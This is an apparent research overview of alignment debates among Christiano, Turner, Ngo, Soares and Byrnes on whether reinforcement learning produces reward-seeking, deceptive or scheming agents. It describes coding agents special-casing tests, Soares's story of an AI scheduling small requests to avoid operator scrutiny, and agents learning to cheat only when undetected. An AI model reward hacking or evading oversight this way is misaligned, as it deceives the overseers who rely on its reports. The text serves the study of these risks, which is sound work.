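### Whether training selects for thinking about reward

Christiano thinks training could well produce something like evaluation-child anyway. In reply to Turner's claim that trained agents will not generally adopt reward as a goal, he argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to select, over time, for systems that choose actions this way.

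One coding agent might try to solve each problem and get a reward when it succeeds. Another might work out what the checker will reward, so it also gets some reward on problems that it can't solve but whose tests it can special-case. If developers then penalize special-casing, the second agent works out again what will be rewarded and reaches a different answer. Much like Yudkowsky's planner, it treats a ban as just more information about what scores well.

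Turner doubted that this kind of thinking would start. An agent that earns reward by reaching the exit of a maze has to tell exits from walls to choose its moves, so training develops that ability, but the maze doesn't require it to represent the part of a computer that holds its reward. Christiano pointed out that you could similarly doubt that gradient descent would take GPT-3, an early language model, from statistical associations between words to thinking about their meanings. He also thought that no special exploration was necessary. Unless developers design the reward with extraordinary care, it differs somewhat from success at the task even when the agent behaves as they intended, so the agent can always gain something by attending to the reward.

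Pretraining seems to support Christiano's view here. Large language models can already describe deep learning at length, as Ngo and colleagues note, so an agent built from one doesn't have to invent the idea of reward.

Turner and Christiano also drew different lessons from evolution. Turner observed that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced humans who mostly don't aim at it, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee a mind that pursues it. Christiano thought that humans do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. He agreed that his argument wasn't a theorem, but he considered a policy's higher score a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

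Christiano's view assumes that the agent understands enough to predict its reward, and that reward and task differ often enough in training for the prediction to be useful. The Sokoban network, which ignores the penalty for each move when it compares paths, is only weak evidence against this view, because it has no knowledge of the world beyond the game. A better test would be to take a capable agent trained for a long time on tasks where attention to the scoring increased its reward, freeze its weights, and tell it that the scoring had changed. If the agent believed this but behaved as before, that would be good evidence against Christiano's view.

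### Money and honesty

Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that has both money and honesty as goals but has a slightly wrong concept of honesty. This policy doesn't have to reason about reward. They expect policies to learn a mixture of goals, and they allow that, with luck, the good ones might prevent serious misbehaviour even in unfamiliar situations. Their main reason for doubting this is the nearest unblocked strategy argument.

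A made-up example shows why small errors matter more as a policy generates more plans. Suppose that 10% of the moneymaking plans it generates are dishonest and that it fails to recognize 1% of those. Each plan then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dishonest and getting through. Suppose also that dishonest plans pay best, so the policy chooses one whenever one gets through. The middle column of the table shows how often that happens. The last column assumes that honesty also influences which plans the policy generates, as Turner would expect, so that only 0.1% of them are dishonest.

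| Plans considered | Honesty only checks plans | Honesty also influences which plans come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

Turner's kind of influence helps a lot in this example, because the policy can consider 100 times as many plans at the same risk. But the calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that the 1% error rate stays the same among the dishonest plans that still come to mind. A policy has less reason to steer away from a scheme it doesn't recognize as dishonest. Its honesty might still steer it away from thoughts that tend to lead to such schemes, like how to mislead a customer without technically lying.

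Turner himself describes something close to this problem. He accepts that in an agent with several values, one value can feed misleading inputs to another. In his example, someone who wants a golden laptop dwells on how buying it would stimulate the economy and so help people. The desire for luxury has shaped the plan to appeal to the person's altruism. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning and thinks it should disappear once an agent is smart enough to work out a settlement among its values.

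This concession matters because a ban can put a trained agent in this position, with a strong, well-practised tendency to get tests to pass and a newer, narrower aversion to one way of doing so. Whether the agent then looks for gaps depends largely on whether the aversion shapes its planning or only leads it to reject finished plans.

Ngo and colleagues' example works best if the agent searches for plans based on its desire for money and applies honesty only when checking the results. Turner assumes that values influence the whole process, including what the agent thinks about next. Researchers could test this by giving an agent whose idea of honesty has known gaps more and more time to think, and measuring the share of its chosen plans that fall into those gaps. A steep rise would count against Turner, while a flat or falling share would count against Ngo and colleagues.

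### Deception without a deceptive thought

Nate Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) after conversations with researchers at large AI labs who seemed to think that simply training an AI not to deceive people had a decent chance of working. He supposes that such training has gone well, and that the AI has internal detectors that shut down deceptive thoughts as they begin to form. It is designing experiments for a biology laboratory, where human operators review its instructions and often reject the longest ones. The AI has no memory of the rejections, so it knows only that long instructions tend to cause delays. Then:

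1. It estimates that its latest instructions, the longest yet, have more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years, so it looks for a way to avoid the delay.
2. It finds that delays depend on how long and how novel the instructions are, and on the kind of questions the operators have asked that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, and the detectors shut them down.
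3. A process that monitors the AI's thinking notices only that some work has stalled. It tries a general remedy, which is to restate the problem as an abstract graph of points and connecting lines. Some of the points stand for operators, and numbers on the lines represent how carefully they tend to check.
4. A brute-force search of the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so much smaller requests first.

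The AI has worked out how to avoid scrutiny. The detectors did not fire because they had never operated on graphs. Extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or solve network routing problems, because it also uses graphs for those tasks. Each step was ordinary problem-solving that had been useful elsewhere.

Soares calls this story fanciful and expects real systems to fail in some other way. His general point is that deceiving the operators would help the AI achieve its aims, and a good problem-solver can discover this fact about the world in many ways. *Truth and Advantage* (2023) compares this fact to the roundness of the Earth. An AI trained never to reason about the Earth's roundness would sooner or later notice it through a line of reasoning that the training hadn't covered. Soares sees at least two ways to avoid the problem. Developers could build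 an AI whose aims really aren't better served by deception, or they could understand its thinking well enough to make sure that it never works out that deception would help.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, wondered why the nearest strategy that the detectors didn't block would be a graph problem and not "something far more mundane". Soares thought this was a fair question. For example, a coding agent with an aversion to special-casing tests might decide to speed up its program by storing the answers for common inputs, and then take those inputs from the visible tests. It would probably think of this much sooner than a graph search, which makes Soares's conclusion more likely. But developers would see mundane tricks more often in training, so they would have more chances to penalize them.

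Xu also thought that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, instead of just penalizing deception. Soares replied that shallow attempts at this would have a similar problem, because the AI might understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it.

Several people objected to the story in the comments:

- Steven Byrnes thought that the AI was doomed from the start because it applied its intelligence to engineering but not to honesty. If it had wanted to be honest as much as it wanted to finish the project, it would have looked for subtle ways in which its plans might mislead people, and avoided them.
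- Another commenter imagined a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Someone suggests letting a computer search for a profitable series of steps and hiring contractors to carry out whatever it finds. A colleague can object that this is just a way to get around the rules. An AI that was averse to deception could reject the graph search for the same reason.
- A third thought that an AI could treat deception as a bad effect on the people it deals with, and use its normal planning to avoid it.

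These objections all assume that the AI cares about honesty as a goal, and one commenter doubted that penalties would make it care. The commenter argued that "invent this technology" is a definite target, but deception takes so many forms that penalties would probably create only a set of reflexes, each tied to a particular form. An AI that reflected on these reflexes would then likely treat them as obstacles. Byrnes agreed that this could happen but didn't think it was inevitable, since an agent can stably want two things at once.

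However, Byrnes suggested that penalties could widen the gaps in a prohibition. If they make an AI avoid thoughts of deception, they may also make it avoid asking whether a plan is deceptive. People are reluctant to look for flaws in their own plans for much the same reason. Byrnes thought, though, that an AI could learn to notice that it was avoiding the question and ask it anyway.

Soares assumes that problem-solving skills carry over to new ways of representing a problem, while trained aversions stay tied to the old ones. The evidence is mixed. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French, which Ngo and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned a general idea of obedience. When Ward and colleagues penalized trivial tests, the aversion carried over to trivial tests in new tasks, but it was unclear whether it carried over to hard-coded answers.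 A more direct experiment would train a model not to cheat on problems stated in ordinary language and then restate the problems abstractly. If the aversion carried over as well as the skill did, Soares's argument would be much weaker.

### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes thinks an AI could want to be honest, but he doesn't expect ordinary rewards and penalties to produce such an AI. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he considers rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects, which include nearly all the rewards in use today. Under such rewards, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. Because no overseer catches everything, the rewards consistently support "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" but only sometimes support "follow the rules". He argues that the agent will, over time,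 learn the rule with the exception.

Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that a policy penalised whenever its supervisors catch it misbehaving learns which useful but unwanted behaviours they miss, so the supervisors have trouble telling whether it has improved or is just cheating more subtly.

Whether this happens depends on which violations the overseer misses. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, suppose the detector catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is the larger one, 4 points. If the misses are random, hacking has no net benefit on average, so the policy has no incentive to hack in any situation. Now suppose the detector catches every hack in a short program and none in a long one, and a tenth of hacks are in long programs. It still catches 90% of hacks, but a hack in a long program always earns the full 3.5 points, however large the penalty for being caught.

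The policy can therefore learn to hack only in long programs, even if it has no concept of getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to also form this concept and apply it to new situations.

Developers might try to prevent this with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to break the rules, and penalize an agent that takes one. Byrnes thinks honeypots are worth using as a check but won't change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner who tries to escape a few times and is harshly punished. Later, a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. If the punishments had removed his desire to escape, he would stay in the prison and wait for the police. It is much more likely that he has only learned which escapes fail.

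The prison example is partly circular, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. An AI would have a comparable desire only if its training had already created one. Undetected cheating could create such a desire, so Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that has often cheated successfully, and weaker for one whose early attempts nearly all failed.

Another hope is that networks will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than the same rule with an exception. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar argument about vases. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning already learns exceptions when they increase reward. For example, a game-playing system can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. A preference for simplicity might determine which rule the agent learns if it had no evidence, but this agent has seen that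 breaking the rules sometimes works. Ward and colleagues' toy model is consistent with this reply, since it stopped using the three penalized words and started using the fourth.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is still a high standard but much lower than perfection. He thought Byrnes was assuming that the misbehaving AI would have perfect abilities but that any AI helping the overseers would have flaws. He also pointed out that developers reward an agent for what it does over some limited period, so a scheme that succeeds only after that period earns no reward in training.

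Byrnes revised his post in response. He granted that AI assistants might keep an agent of similar ability from going very far down this path, but maintained that the agent would still want to break the rules if it was sure of getting away with it. By analogy, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space, even though nobody needs to worry that he will.

The example of the long programs supports Shah, because misses did harm there only when they were predictable. But an agent that can study its overseer will find patterns in misses that look random to a simpler policy, so the standard Shah describes gets harder to meet as agents improve.

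Byrnes is hopeful about rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, which he believes is how human social instincts work. A commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to game these rewards too. Byrnes partly agreed, and he has not yet worked out when such rewards would avoid the problem.

Byrnes's argument assumes that an agent can predict when it will get caught, and that it will generalize from small undetected violations to a broad willingness to break rules. To test this, researchers could train an agent with an overseer that always misses one recognizable kind of hack, then give it a very different task and convince it that nobody will check the result. If the agent cheated no more than when it expected a check, it would have learned an exception for that one kind of hack rather than for anything that goes unchecked, which would count against his argument.

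### Why today's models might be an exception

One objection is that developers routinely train chat models on human feedback, and the models don't appear to be plotting anything. Byrnes agrees that these models are different. Most of their abilities come from pretraining, while the feedback mainly makes their answers more polite and relevant. Developers also limit how far this training can change the model. Without that limit, he expects the model would learn to exploit odd cases in the reward and end up producing harmless nonsense such as "bean bean bean". The same limit couldn't protect an agent that got most of its abilities from reinforcement learning, because it would stop the agent from learning anything impressive.

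He is less confident about models trained with automatic checks, such as coding agents. These have often lied and cheated, although mostly in obvious ways that developers know how to train away. He thinks such training probably hasn't produced serious scheming yet but could if developers took it far enough, because it gradually dilutes the good behaviour that models pick up in pretraining.

The exception is therefore a matter of degree, and it has probably been shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning and drop the KL penalty. Developers could track this by measuring how much an agent's cheating depends on whether it expects to be checked. If that dependence kept growing during reinforcement learning, the agent would be learning what Byrnes predicts.
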